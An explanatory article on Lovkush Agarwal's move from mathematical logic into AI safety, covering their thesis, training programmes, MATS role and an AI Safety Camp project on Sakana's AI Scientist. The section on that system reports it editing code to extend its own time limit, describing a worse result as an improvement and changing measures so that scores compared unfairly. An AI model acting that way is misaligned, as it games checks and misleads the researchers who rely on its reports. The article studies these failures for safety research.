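# Lovkush Agarwal's move from mathematics lecturing into AI safety research

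## Agarwal's career and stated views

Lovkush Agarwal is a mathematician who moved into AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. They trained in mathematical logic, lectured in mathematics and worked as a data scientist. By February 2026 they were a research manager at the London office of MATS, a programme that pairs people new to alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) with experienced mentors. Their short public record consists of a staff biography, some mathematics, a blog about an earlier career change and some forum comments.

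According to MATS's biography, *Lovkush Agarwal*, Agarwal took a master's degree and a PhD in pure mathematics between 2008 and 2016, lectured from 2017 to 2020, and worked as a data scientist from 2021 to 2024. In 2024 and 2025 they "upskilled", meaning that they learned enough machine learning and safety research to work in the field, by taking part in a series of training programmes and working as a teaching assistant on a few. They then started their job at MATS.

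Agarwal first heard in the mid-2010s about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced systems could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. According to MATS, Agarwal decided to change career only with the recent rise of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. By then they had known about the risk for most of a decade and had taken up two other jobs. MATS describes the decision in one sentence and doesn't mention a particular model, book or conversation.

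### Research in mathematical logic

Agarwal submitted their doctoral thesis, *Reducts of ℵ0-Categorical Structures*, at the University of Leeds in July 2016, under the supervision of John Truss. The name, field and year all fit the MATS biography. Roughly speaking, Agarwal (2016) set out to find how many different ways there are to throw away information about a mathematical object.

The objects are "structures", each of which is a set of points with some relations between them. A reduct of a structure has the same points, but only relations definable from the original ones. Two reducts count as one if each can be defined from the other.

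For example, the fractions in order of size have exactly five reducts. The first is the original order. The second forgets which end of the line is which, so you still know that 2 lies between 1 and 3, but not whether 1 or 3 is the smallest. The third bends the line into a circle, so that 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 are the same arrangement while 3, 2, 1 runs the other way round. The fourth keeps the circle but forgets its direction. The fifth drops the order altogether and leaves a bare set of points. A 1976 paper by Peter Cameron implied this list, but *Around homogeneity* (2026) recounts that Cameron did not know at the time that he was proving it.

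Sometimes information that seems lost can be recovered. Suppose you keep only the list of triples in which x is less than y and y is less than z. You can still recover the whole order, because x is less than y exactly when some z completes such a triple.

Agarwal counts reducts through their symmetries, the rearrangements of the points that preserve every relation. Discarding information can add symmetries but never remove them. For example, swapping every fraction for its negative reverses the order, but it is a symmetry if we ignore which end of the line is which. For the structures in the thesis, reducts correspond one-to-one with the groups of rearrangements that contain all the original symmetries and are "closed", a technical condition about limits.

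Agarwal's own result concerns the generic digraph, an infinite network of points and one-way arrows that contains a copy of every finite network of that kind. For any three finite groups of points that do not overlap, some further point has arrows to every point in the first group, arrows from every point in the second, and no connection with the third. Agarwal proved that this network has exactly eleven reducts, counting the network itself and the bare set of points.

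Five of the eleven appear once you forget which way the arrows point. What remains is the random graph, whose five reducts the logician Simon Thomas had found in 1991. The other six are the original network and five versions that blur the directions in a controlled way:

- you can no longer tell the network from the one with every arrow reversed;
- you can no longer tell it from the one with the arrows reversed at a single point;
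- both of those at once;
- you can no longer tell it from a "rotated" one, in which, at a single point, outgoing arrows become incoming, incoming arrows vanish, and gaps become outgoing arrows;
- rotation together with the reversal of every arrow.

Showing that there is no twelfth is harder than finding the eleven. Any closed group of symmetries strictly larger than the network's own must contain a map that fails to preserve an arrow between two particular points. That map may be irregular everywhere else, so Agarwal uses a lemma to replace it with a "canonical function", which does the same thing to those two points but otherwise treats alike all pairs of points that stand in the same relation to each other and to those two. There are only finitely many kinds of pair, so a canonical function can behave in only finitely many ways. Agarwal goes through them and shows that in every case the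 group must contain the full reversal, the reversal at a point, or the rotation. Agarwal then completes the list with more checking of the same sort.

The thesis has little connection to computing beyond canonical functions, which Manuel Bodirsky and Michael Pinsker had developed to study constraint satisfaction problems, a topic in theoretical computer science.

The wider motive was Thomas's conjecture that every countable homogeneous structure with finitely many basic relations has only finitely many reducts. A structure is homogeneous if any two finite pieces of it that look alike can be carried onto each other by a symmetry of the whole. The known counts were finite, but a small change to a structure could change them greatly. Agarwal notes that marking a single point in the ordered rational numbers raises the number of reducts from 5 to 116. The conjecture was open in 2016, and the generic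 digraph was another case that supported it.

Agarwal had circulated that case earlier, in *Reducts of the Generic Digraph* (2014). In *$2^{\aleph_0}$ pairwise non-isomorphic maximal-closed subgroups of Sym$(\mathbb{N})$*, Agarwal and Kompatscher (2015) studied the Henson digraphs, which are like the generic digraph except that certain finite patterns may not occur in them. They classified the reducts of all the Henson digraphs at once, the first time anyone had done so for uncountably many homogeneous structures. As many of these digraphs as there are real numbers have no reducts apart from themselves and the bare set, so any loss of information leaves only the bare set. This settled a question of the logician Dugald Macpherson about how many closed groups of symmetries are as large as they can be without containing every rearrangement. Both papers appeared in logic journals, and *Structures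 with Small Orbit Growth* (2018) cites them.

### From lecturing to data science

Agarwal decided to leave lecturing in early 2020 and, on David Robinson's advice, started a blog to record what they were learning. The blog, on which Agarwal posted dozens of entries, covers the move into data science and is the only account of a career change in their own words. Agarwal does not appear to have published anything about the later move into AI safety on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field discusses its work.

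The early entries are exercises, and Agarwal was open about the ones that went badly. Agarwal built a neural network from scratch and trained a first one on handwritten digits. They tried to predict credit card fraud over six posts, wrote programs to play noughts and crosses and the board game Pentago, and scraped past papers for STEP, a mathematics entrance exam. In summaries from the summer of 2020, Agarwal (2020) reports a major bug in that scraper, a first contribution to an open-source project, and in September a first image classifier, which eventually worked but was "particularly frustrating". By then they were also partway through FastAI, a free online deep learning course. Agarwal had therefore first worked with neural networks at least four years before they began retraining for AI safety in 2024.

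### The job at MATS

MATS aims to find and train people to reduce the risks from advanced AI, which it regards as the world's most urgent problem and the one shortest of talent, according to its job advertisement *Senior Research Manager* (2025). In the first three months of 2025, it supported about 80 fellows (also called scholars) with around 40 mentors over a ten-week research phase. The strongest fellows can stay on for an extension, and another MATS advertisement, *Program Manager*, puts recent extension cohorts at 70 to 80 people. By the end of the extension, MATS reports, fellows typically have at least one publication at a major machine learning conference and a next job lined up.

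The mentor supervises the research, and the research manager does most of the other work. *About my Job*, by a research manager who worked for MATS in London from the start of 2025, describes the role. The manager meets each scholar for about half an hour a week to review progress, plan the next experiments and set goals. The manager spends about another hour per scholar reading drafts, tidying notes for the mentor, and helping with grant and job applications. Some of the work is closer to coaching, and some is logistics. Asked to divide fifteen points among the main parts of the role according to their own strengths, the manager gave six to managing people, four to research supervision, three to project management and two to life coaching, and added that colleagues had divided theirs very differently.

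The manager found pushing back on scholars the hard part. Too much support and too little criticism early on can leave a scholar running experiments from which they learn nothing. In the manager's experience, pushing back does not always require deep technical knowledge of the project, because much of the value comes from making the scholar think about their priorities and what they are unsure of.

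Research management differs from independent research, in which a researcher picks a question, does the work and is judged by the result. A research manager contributes to many projects without owning any of them, and most of what they achieve appears under other people's names. A list of papers would therefore be a poor way to judge Agarwal's time at MATS, and the organisation publishes nothing about individual managers that could be used instead.

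MATS describes Agarwal's role as giving "technical guidance to scholars across multiple alignment research areas", which sounds closer to supervision than the job described in *About my Job*. The phrase is weak evidence of what he does in particular, because MATS uses the same wording in *Perusha Moodley*, its biography of a London colleague with a doctorate in deep reinforcement learning and 18 years in software.

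MATS listed Agarwal as a research manager in February 2026. No later public record confirms or contradicts this, so it is uncertain whether they still hold the post in December. The programme itself still seems to be doing well. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2 December 2026), Garg analysed projects from four fellowships, including MATS, to see which research directions the field is favouring.

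### Forum comments on commitment and disagreement

Someone using the name Lovkush, with no surname, comments occasionally on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Lovkush has asked about the funding of AI Safety Camp, one of the programmes Agarwal went through, and mentions having given about 20 practice interviews for mathematical subjects at Oxford and Cambridge. This is very probably Agarwal, but the views below are attributed to Lovkush because the identification rests on the matching first name and background.

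The most substantial of them come from an argument about how much of their lives people should devote to helping others. The other commenter doubted that most people on the forum were completely committed to it. This commenter accepted that a committed person needs some social life to stay productive in the long term, but thought it disingenuous to claim that this adds up to something close to a normal life. The argument has some force, because if rest is justified only by making you more useful, it is justified only until more rest stops doing so, and few people's evenings and holidays would meet that standard.

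Lovkush replied that they probably disagreed but that it depended on definitions, and asked what a fully committed life would look like. They immediately conceded the main criticism. They said they were not trying to commit completely, could give more and still live comfortably, and accepted that this might not be morally acceptable "in some objective sense". They valued other things besides helping people, including their own enjoyment, and did not see why they should be the one to do more when the rest of society does so little.

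Agarwal argues that a bigger community will probably achieve more, so its standards should be attainable. They think the 10% Pledge, a promise to give away a tenth of one's income, is a great benchmark. As an example, they cite the philosopher Peter Singer, a figurehead of the movement, who they say believes veganism is morally right and cooks vegan food at home but will eat vegetarian food when others are cooking.

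A hundred people who give a tenth of their income raise as much as twenty people on the same pay who give half. The claim therefore depends on how many people would leave, or never join, if the standard went up. Lovkush offers no evidence on that, and says they have "no solid reasoning", only some reasons. The claim also doesn't address the other commenter's point, which was about what full commitment would demand of a person. One can believe both that a movement should ask for a tenth and that someone who means to do all they can should give far more. The two were mostly discussing different questions, and Lovkush's question about definitions was the right one to pursue.

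Lovkush showed the same concern for numbers in a comment on Moral Ambition, a project whose principles they found very close to those of effective altruism. They liked the project and thought the forum should know about it. But they found its criticisms of effective altruism weak, or aimed at a straw man, and worried that a biased picture might put off people who would otherwise have joined.

Lovkush joined a dispute over the speakers at Manifest, a forecasting conference, after critics accused some of them of racism and support for eugenics. Reading the thread, Lovkush found it hard to tell what people meant, which facts were in dispute and who had misrepresented whom. Lovkush proposed an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on an account of where they differ and what would settle it, and began one by listing the disagreements they could see: whether the accusations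 against particular speakers were fair, how closely effective altruists should associate with the forecasting and rationality communities, and where an event should draw the line between free speech and moderation.

For the empirical questions, Lovkush suggested prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. Their example was the share of effective altruists who would agree that a given person should not have been an invited speaker. They said they were new to such markets and did not feel able to set up a question without an objective resolution. The example has this problem, since someone would have to run a survey to settle the bets, and the survey would answer the question directly. It would also measure only what people think of the invitation, while the thread's dispute was closer to whether the invitation was wrong. The adversarial collaboration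 is the better of the two proposals for addressing that dispute.

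## Retraining through courses and research programmes

MATS names five programmes that Agarwal took part in during 2024 and 2025. ML4Good and ARENA are courses, while participants in SPAR, AI Safety Camp and Algoverse work on research projects. MATS lists the five as examples, so there may have been others, and does not say in what order Agarwal did them. The only one with a public date is AI Safety Camp, where Agarwal led a project between January and April 2025.

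### The courses

ML4Good runs free bootcamps. In 2024 they lasted ten days, and it asked applicants for some coding experience and a wish to make a difference in AI safety. Participants worked through a technical curriculum by coding together, with mentors' help. They also heard talks from people in the field, discussed the research literature and got careers advice. By 2026 the camps lasted eight days, full time and residential, and had separate technical and governance tracks. ML4Good was still filling its autumn camps in July 2026, according to its *Autumn '26 Re-application* form.

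ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, takes four to five weeks, full time and in person, at a shared AI safety office in London. In January and February 2026 ARENA taught one topic a week:

- the basics of neural networks, in an optional first week;
- transformers, the networks behind large language models, and mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a network computes its outputs by studying its internals;
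- reinforcement learning, or training by reward, including the version that companies use to shape chatbots with human ratings;
- evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

Participants spend the last week on a project of their own and on planning their next job.

ARENA wants people who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, according to a call for applicants reproduced in *Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*. A mathematician already meets the mathematical requirements, but admission is more selective than the stated minimum suggests. About 370 people applied for 30 places in the early 2026 round, and applicants had to pass a coding test and an interview. The 29 who attended included seven people who were doing or had recently finished a doctorate, seven software engineers and one data scientist. ARENA has since written a new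 chapter on alignment science for its eighth round.

Agarwal also worked as a teaching assistant at ML4Good, ARENA, ARBOx and BlueDot. ARENA participants spend most of the early days working through programming exercises in pairs, while the assistants explain the material and help pairs who get stuck. Participants in the 2026 round praised the assistants for explaining things several times and for keeping to the core material when a question might have led the class away from it. One assistant in that round also looked after the computing infrastructure. ARENA's list of assistants for the round does not include Agarwal, who must therefore have helped with an earlier one. ML4Good invites people who already work in AI safety to teach for eight days, as a short break from their normal jobs.

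ARBOx is a roughly two-week bootcamp in Oxford. Its fourth round, from 28 June to 10 July 2026, had a technical stream and a new stream for people who want safety jobs outside research, according to PulseAugur's *AI Safety Bootcamp Oxford offers technical and generalist tracks*. BlueDot is best known for AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that MATS has recommended to its applicants. MATS does not say which BlueDot course Agarwal helped teach, or when.

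### The research programmes

SPAR pairs newcomers with professionals who want help on a project. It is remote, takes 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, and ends with a day of presentations to safety organisations. Applicants need no research experience, and many have none, though mentors often look for a background in a technical subject or policy. SPAR reports that most projects lead to a paper or preprint with the newcomers as co-authors. Its spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May.

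AI Safety Camp asks for similar hours, but its project leads need not be established researchers. For the 2025 edition, it invited anyone with a project idea and some research experience to apply as a lead. The organisers help leads turn their ideas into plans, and the leads then choose their own teams. Team members commit to at least ten hours a week for three months. They may join only one team, because people who joined two in the past usually dropped out of one. Teams in the 2024 edition met weekly and gave a final presentation, and the camp encouraged those who worked well together to continue afterwards. In 2023, the camp told applicants that some projects were open to people with no background in AI safety, mathematics or machine learning. The camp ran again from January to April 2026.

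Algoverse also puts participants on research projects. Agarwal's projects at Algoverse and SPAR are not public.

### Choices for a mathematician who knows some data science

Career changers have to decide how much machine learning to learn before applying anywhere. The people who got into ARENA in 2026 were not experts, and on arrival rated themselves 6.2 out of ten on neural networks and 4.9 on PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use to build them. They estimated that the basics would have taken them 1.6 weeks to learn on their own, compared with 3.2 weeks for interpretability and 3.0 for reinforcement learning. This suggests learning the basics at home and saving the taught time for specialised material. Agarwal had a head start because he had built a neural network from scratch in 2020.

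A course covers more material than a project, but a project gives you something to show and collaborators who have seen you work. The time commitment may matter more, since a working data scientist can fit SPAR or AI Safety Camp around a job, while ARENA means about a month off. Some people defend the full-time format, including one ARENA participant who wrote in 2026 that they didn't think they would have succeeded remotely.

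Two other career changers have described how a part-time project helped them. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as an AI Safety Camp project, wrote in January 2025 that without it they would probably have started working full time in the field at least a year later. The camp quotes this in an appeal for money. Erik Leklem, who was leaving a US government career in national security, commented on the camp's 2026 fundraiser that it had been a big part of the push to move into AI safety full time. Both were helping the camp raise money, so they are not a random sample of participants.

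Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes open to outsiders and notes that most require neither a PhD nor earlier machine learning publications. A full-time fellowship is also much shorter than a doctorate. At LASR Labs, for example, teams of three or four write a paper in 13 weeks under an experienced researcher. Someone who already has a doctorate in mathematics has even less reason to start another, since they have research training and mainly lack knowledge of the subject. Under AI Safety Camp's 2026 rules, a year of doctoral study is enough research experience to lead a research project there. A degree makes more sense for someone who has never done research and wants several years of supervision.

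In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy described moving into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Timing is part of the difficulty. Larkin points out that programmes usually recruit once or twice a year and keep applications open only briefly, so many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed by October 2026. Deadlines may therefore affect the order in which someone takes these programmes as much as any plan does.

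### Evidence that the programmes work

ARENA surveys its participants on arrival and on the last day. In early 2026, participants' average self-rating rose from 3.7 to 7.0 in interpretability, from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 in evaluations. Beginners often misjudge how much they know, so ARENA also asked at the end how accurate the first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. This is mildly reassuring, though it is also a self-assessment.

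Participants estimated that learning all of ARENA's material alone would have taken 9.4 weeks, so the four weeks of teaching took about five weeks less. This is a more useful measure of what ARENA adds than whether participants improved, since I'd expect almost anyone who spends a month on the material to improve. Participants also valued things they could not have got from a textbook. Of the 29, 12 mentioned personal connections as the most valuable gain, and 12 mentioned confidence.

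The evidence on jobs is weaker because it comes from the last day of ARENA, which is too early to count who got hired. Four participants were then in hiring processes for technical safety roles, one of them as a direct result of being at ARENA, and nearly all the others were applying or planning to.

AI Safety Camp has better evidence, because outsiders examined what its alumni did. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, traced 101 people from three earlier online editions. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but published at least one thing afterwards, excluding work from their camp project. After removing those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, Holton and Yagudin were left with eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

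Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every edition of the camp. Of the 24 who replied, about a tenth of the total, four said the camp was pivotal to their starting alignment research and eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, it was pivotal for 1.6% of all participants. Holton and Yagudin put the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence, and the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher.

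The camp's organisers commissioned this assessment, and both directors of the firm that produced it are camp alumni, although Holton investigated independently. I think the measure is a bigger problem. The eight people may already have been on their way into the field, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge. Counting publications also leaves out people who contribute in other ways, such as by managing other people's research, as Agarwal went on to do.

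AI Safety Camp's own record is longer and harder to interpret. It lists dozens of jobs, including those of two founders and four employees of the safety organisation Apollo Research, and $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. By my arithmetic, about two-thirds of that money went to two projects, one on policy for high-risk AI and the other on whether advanced AI can be made safe at all, so a typical team is unlikely to receive anything close to what those two did.

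ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot, ML4Good and AI Safety Camp have not published a comparison between their participants and similar people who did not take part. Such a comparison is needed to judge a programme's effect, because applicants are already keen and often able, and might have done well without it. The obvious comparison group is applicants who narrowly missed a place. ARENA could also use people who were selected but could not attend, as happened with nine of the 34 it chose from the early 2026 applications. Nine people are too few to support a conclusion, and whatever kept them away may also have affected their careers, but pooling such cases across programmes and years would take little work.

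A comparison of near misses would tell us little about exceptional people, who will be well above the cut-off. This is a limitation if a few such people do most of the good, though they are also the most likely to have found a way into the field regardless. The comparison also would not settle whether a graduate's employer could have hired someone just as good. That matters more as the field fills up, and AI Safety Camp's organisers wrote, when raising money for the 2026 edition, that the main shortages had become money for salaries and people to manage organisations.

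### The dispute over AI Safety Camp

When the camp ran short of money, critics argued that it had fallen behind. They said it could no longer expect the best applicants because MATS had become more prestigious and the big AI companies had their own residencies, and that few of the papers it listed were recent. One grantmaker who had supported earlier editions turned down a later one because most of the project leads and research directions looked weak.

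One of the organisers conceded that the camp's participants are less able on average but said this is deliberate. MATS matches a few strong applicants with a few well-known mentors, while the camp accepts little-known leads and people who cannot leave their jobs. Some of its participants later get into MATS. A former participant in both thought MATS more valuable but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper.

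I find the reply partly convincing. A programme for people who want to try the work should not have to match the average ability of one that is highly selective. One reader at first found the criticism helpful, but decided after seeing the replies that the comparison with MATS was not very useful. The grantmaker's objection still stands, however. Even cheap projects take up the time of everyone on the team, and if the leads are weak, participants may learn less than they would have elsewhere.

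Agarwal seems to have taken an interest in the camp's finances before leading a project there. After the 2024 edition, Agarwal asked the organisers which funders they had approached and why those funders had said no, naming Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and Nonlinear. Agarwal understood that the camp had managed to raise only enough for a budget version of the 2025 edition, and inferred that it would soon need money for the next one.

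An organiser confirmed this and added that the team had received no income for running the 2024 edition, which had 150 participants. The organiser thought the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's grant programmes and that their own public criticism of the funder had not helped. Open Philanthropy was, however, a major backer of ARENA and gave it £817,200 in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. If that paid for two or three rounds of about 28 people, ARENA received roughly £10,000 to £15,000 per participant. The budgets in Holton and Yagudin's assessment work out at $600 to $3,000 per camp participant, though ARENA's costs include a month's accommodation in London.

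The 2026 edition went ahead, but the camp had no money for stipends when it invited project leads. The organisers sought $126,000 for the following edition's basic running costs, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations until the end of March 2026.

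## Leading a first project on automating AI safety research

From January to April 2025, Agarwal led a six-person AI Safety Camp project called "AI Safety Scientist". It built on the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI had released in August 2024. The system chains together language-model tools to do machine learning research, from the first idea to a finished paper. In the project proposal, Agarwal described its output as "weak graduate level research for about $15 per paper" and proposed adapting and refining the system for safety research.

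By the end, the team described its aim more modestly, as learning about the automation of research and trying to automate some safety research. The members spent the early weeks learning how the first version of the AI Scientist worked, then split into three groups. One worked on automating model evaluations ("evals"). Another worked on a template that would let the AI Scientist study steering vectors, a way of changing a model's behaviour from the inside. A template is the starting code the system needs for each research area. The third group worked on AI control, stopping a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Only the template group clearly kept to the original plan of adapting Sakana's system.

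The team, which included Agarwal's later MATS colleague Perusha Moodley, reported these activities but no findings. Neither the team nor Agarwal appears to have published the project's code, slides or full proposal, and no other research by Agarwal on AI models is public. Some other teams from the same edition finished with a paper or a workshop submission, but Agarwal's team had set out partly to learn.

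The team had little time. If all six people worked the camp's minimum of 10 hours a week for about 13 weeks, they would put in 780 hours, or 260 per group, including shared study. If the shared study took four weeks, each group had about 180 hours left, roughly a month of full-time work for one person. These estimates may be too high, because the camp also lists one of the six on another team.

### How the first AI Scientist works

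The AI Scientist needs a person to first write a template, which contains a small working experiment, code to plot the results, a description of the task, one or two example ideas and a blank paper. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used three templates. One trained image-style generators on simple two-dimensional shapes, and another trained small language models. The third studied "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data.

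The system then goes through five steps:

1. **Ideas.** A language model reads the template and proposes research ideas one after another, taking account of those it already has. Each idea comes with an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility.
2. **Novelty check.** The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops any idea that looks too close to existing work.
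3. **Experiments.** Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model, edits the template's code and runs it. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider sees the error and tries again, up to four times. After each experiment it writes notes and plans the next, for up to five rounds.
4. **Write-up.** Aider fills in the blank paper section by section from its notes and charts. The system searches for papers to cite, cuts repetition and fixes formatting errors.
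5. **Review.** Another model scores the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 a paper, but it varied by model. Across the three templates, Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned 154 ideas into 83 papers for about $750, or $9 each. GPT-4o completed only 45 papers for about $900, or $20 each, partly because of formatting problems. Claude's papers were the best, and the automated reviewer gave them average scores between 3.4 and 4.1, depending on the template. Human reviewers give an accepted NeurIPS paper about 6.

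Some of the failures are themselves of interest to safety researchers. When experiments ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one paper, it reported an increase from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower values were better on that measure.

### An independent test of version 1

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested version 1 of the AI Scientist on a new subject, reducing the energy that recommender systems use. They supplied two ideas, and the system, running on GPT-4o, generated ten more. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't fix.

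With a sample of only twelve, this result alone is compatible with a true failure rate of about 15% to 72%. But it is close to the result of Sakana's original tests, in which GPT-4o failed to complete experiments for 49% of the ideas that passed its novelty check (67 of 136).

The experiments that did run may be the bigger problem. One tried to save energy by using fewer repetitions in cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. The system was supposed to compare two, three, four and five repetitions but left the number at two throughout. It also didn't rerun the standard method for comparison, yet reported that the new method performed better, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. A mistake like this is harder to notice than a crash, so it can end up in a paper. In safety research, it could lead someone to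 trust a safeguard that doesn't work.

The novelty check did badly too. It labelled all twelve ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique.

Beel and colleagues spent $42 on seven papers, or $6 each, so Sakana's figure of about $15 per paper is believable as the cost of using the language model, but it leaves out people's time. Writing the template took 15 hours, and thinking of ideas and checking the output took about ten more, or around 3.5 hours per paper. At $20 an hour, that would be $70 per paper, far more than the model cost.

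An undergraduate who knew Python well built a template in fifteen hours, which also suggests that Agarwal's template group had enough time to build one. A steering template would probably take longer, because it has to access a language model's internals, but the group should still have had most of its 180 to 260 hours left to run it and check the results.

### Version 2 and Agarwal's objection

Sakana published its report on version 2, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025, the last month of the camp. According to the report, the new version no longer needs a template for each topic. It starts from a broad research direction, writes its own first code and works through four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of which components matter.

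Version 1 built each experiment on the one before it, so an early mistake or dull choice could affect all the later ones. Version 2 runs several variants at once, tries to repair the broken ones and develops the promising ones. A language model picks the best result of each stage as the starting point for the next.

Sakana submitted three of version 2's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. One, which reported that a proposed training method did not help, got an average score of 6.33. This was enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. The result was a real advance on version 1, but the bar was fairly low. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. People had also chosen the most promising outputs at each stage. Sakana's researchers judged none of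 the three papers good enough for the main conference.

The same week that Sakana released the report and code, lovkush, who is almost certainly Agarwal, challenged the claim that version 2 had eliminated human-written templates. In *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, lovkush, who had been experimenting with version 1, reported that version 2's first instruction is to propose ideas that can start "from the provided codebase", and that the idea-generation code loads such a codebase. They concluded that the claim was literally false.

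Agarwal also recognised that a version 1 template is a complete experiment on a particular question, while the code supplied with version 2 is a generic routine for loading data and training a network. The version 2 code leaves far more room for new research. Agarwal said they had only skimmed the report and might have misunderstood something.

It seems right that Sakana's description didn't match its released code, but the title's suggestion of lying goes further than the evidence. Agarwal noticed that the code still used the name of a version 1 template as a default, so the instruction could also be left over from version 1. Lu and colleagues have since described version 2 as able to write its own starting code, and say that for the workshop they simply gave it the theme.

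Agarwal also pointed to a note in Sakana's code repository that version 2 does not necessarily write better papers than version 1, especially when version 1 has a strong template. Version 1 succeeds more often on tasks with a clear objective, while version 2 explores more widely and fails more often. The release of version 2 therefore did not immediately make the work on a steering template obsolete.

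AI companies have strong reasons to improve automated research systems, so a small volunteer team is unlikely to contribute much there. It can contribute more by preparing safety problems in a form that these systems can work on. Researchers can study steering vectors on small open models, so work on them is less open to the usual objection that serious research of this kind needs the best models and a lot of computing power, which favours the companies' own safety teams.

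### What a steering-vector template has to contain

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To make a steering vector, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, for example cheerful and gloomy ones, and record the activations at one layer. The vector v is the average for the first set minus the average for the second. They then add it to the activations h on a new prompt, multiplied by a strength a:

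h' = h + a × v

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two cheerful prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2), and two gloomy ones give (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average (1, 3). The steering vector is (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). If a new prompt gives (2, 2), adding the vector at a strength of 0.5 changes it to (3.5, 1.5), which is closer to the cheerful average. A strength of 2 changes it to (8, 0), well outside the range of the original four activations. Steering this strongly tends to make a model's output repetitive and factually wrong.

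An average can also hide disagreement between pairs of prompts. Pairing each cheerful prompt with a gloomy one here gives differences of (2, −1) and (4, −1), which point in similar directions. Differences of (7, −1) and (−1, −1) would give the same steering vector, even though their first numbers have opposite signs. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that steering works on average, but its effect varies from sample to sample and is unreliable for many behaviours. A template should therefore record the effect on each prompt as well as the average.

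Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine learning experiments, lists the files in a version 1 template. For steering vectors, they would need to hold roughly the following:

| File | Contents for steering vectors |
|---|---|
| experiment.py | A small open model, the contrasting prompts, and code to compute the vector, add it at a chosen layer and score the model's answers |
| plot.py | Charts of the target behaviour and of text quality at each strength |
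| prompt.json | The research goal and a description of the task |
| seed_ideas.json | One or two example ideas, such as comparing layers |
| latex folder | A blank paper and its style files |

Steering suits version 1 because computing a vector requires no training, so an experiment can finish in minutes, and the layer, strength and prompts are obvious things to vary. Scoring is the difficult part. The template has to measure quality as well as cheerfulness, because a vector that makes every answer cheerful but incoherent shouldn't count as a success. It also needs comparisons with the unsteered model and with asking the model to be cheerful, since plain instructions often work better than steering.

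The scoring code should be somewhere the AI Scientist cannot edit. Version 1 can rewrite anything in the experiment file, and Lu and colleagues found that when it changed a measure, it sometimes still compared the new scores with old ones.

### Automating an eval

To test whether a model agrees with users who are wrong, a person first has to define what counts as agreeing. A language model can then write several hundred questions in which a user states a false belief, and remove duplicates and questions where the user is actually right. The model under test answers them, and a grader, usually another language model, marks each answer. Finally, people mark a sample of the answers to check the grader's marks.

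The last step is slow, but skipping it is a mistake, as The AI Scientist's reviewer shows. That reviewer is also an automated eval, but it grades papers instead of answers. Lu and colleagues tested several models as reviewers on 500 papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted all the papers that ICLR had accepted, but also 95% of those ICLR had rejected. GPT-4o-mini rejected 94% of the accepted papers and 99% of the rejected ones.

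GPT-4o-mini still agreed with the conference on 65% of the papers, because the conference had rejected most of them. A better measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a reviewer's success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. Claude's rates were 100% and 5%, and GPT-4o-mini's were 6% and 99%. Both average about 53%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

A safety eval can fail in the same way. If 95% of a model's answers are harmless, a grader that calls everything harmless is right 95% of the time and never finds a problem. One warning sign is that scores hardly change between models known to behave differently. Mixing in answers that people have already marked as harmful or harmless exposes the fault quickly.

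Some of the reviewers' bias was easy to correct. When Lu and colleagues made Claude accept only papers it had scored 8 or higher, its balanced accuracy rose to 59%. Their best reviewer, which used GPT-4o, reached 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. But Beel and colleagues then gave the AI Scientist's reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which human reviewers had accepted. It rejected nine and accepted one that the human reviewers had rejected. It also rejected all seven of the AI Scientist's own papers, which was reasonable, but missed their most serious faults, including missing sections and flawed results. An eval can therefore give the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which checking the verdicts alone will not reveal.

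### Automated research in 2026

By 2026 the idea behind Agarwal's project looked much more practical. Lu and colleagues ran the AI Scientist with a series of language models and found that its papers improved with newer models and with more computing power. With recent models, the average paper came close to the standard for a workshop. The failure rates from 2024 and early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what a similar system could do now.

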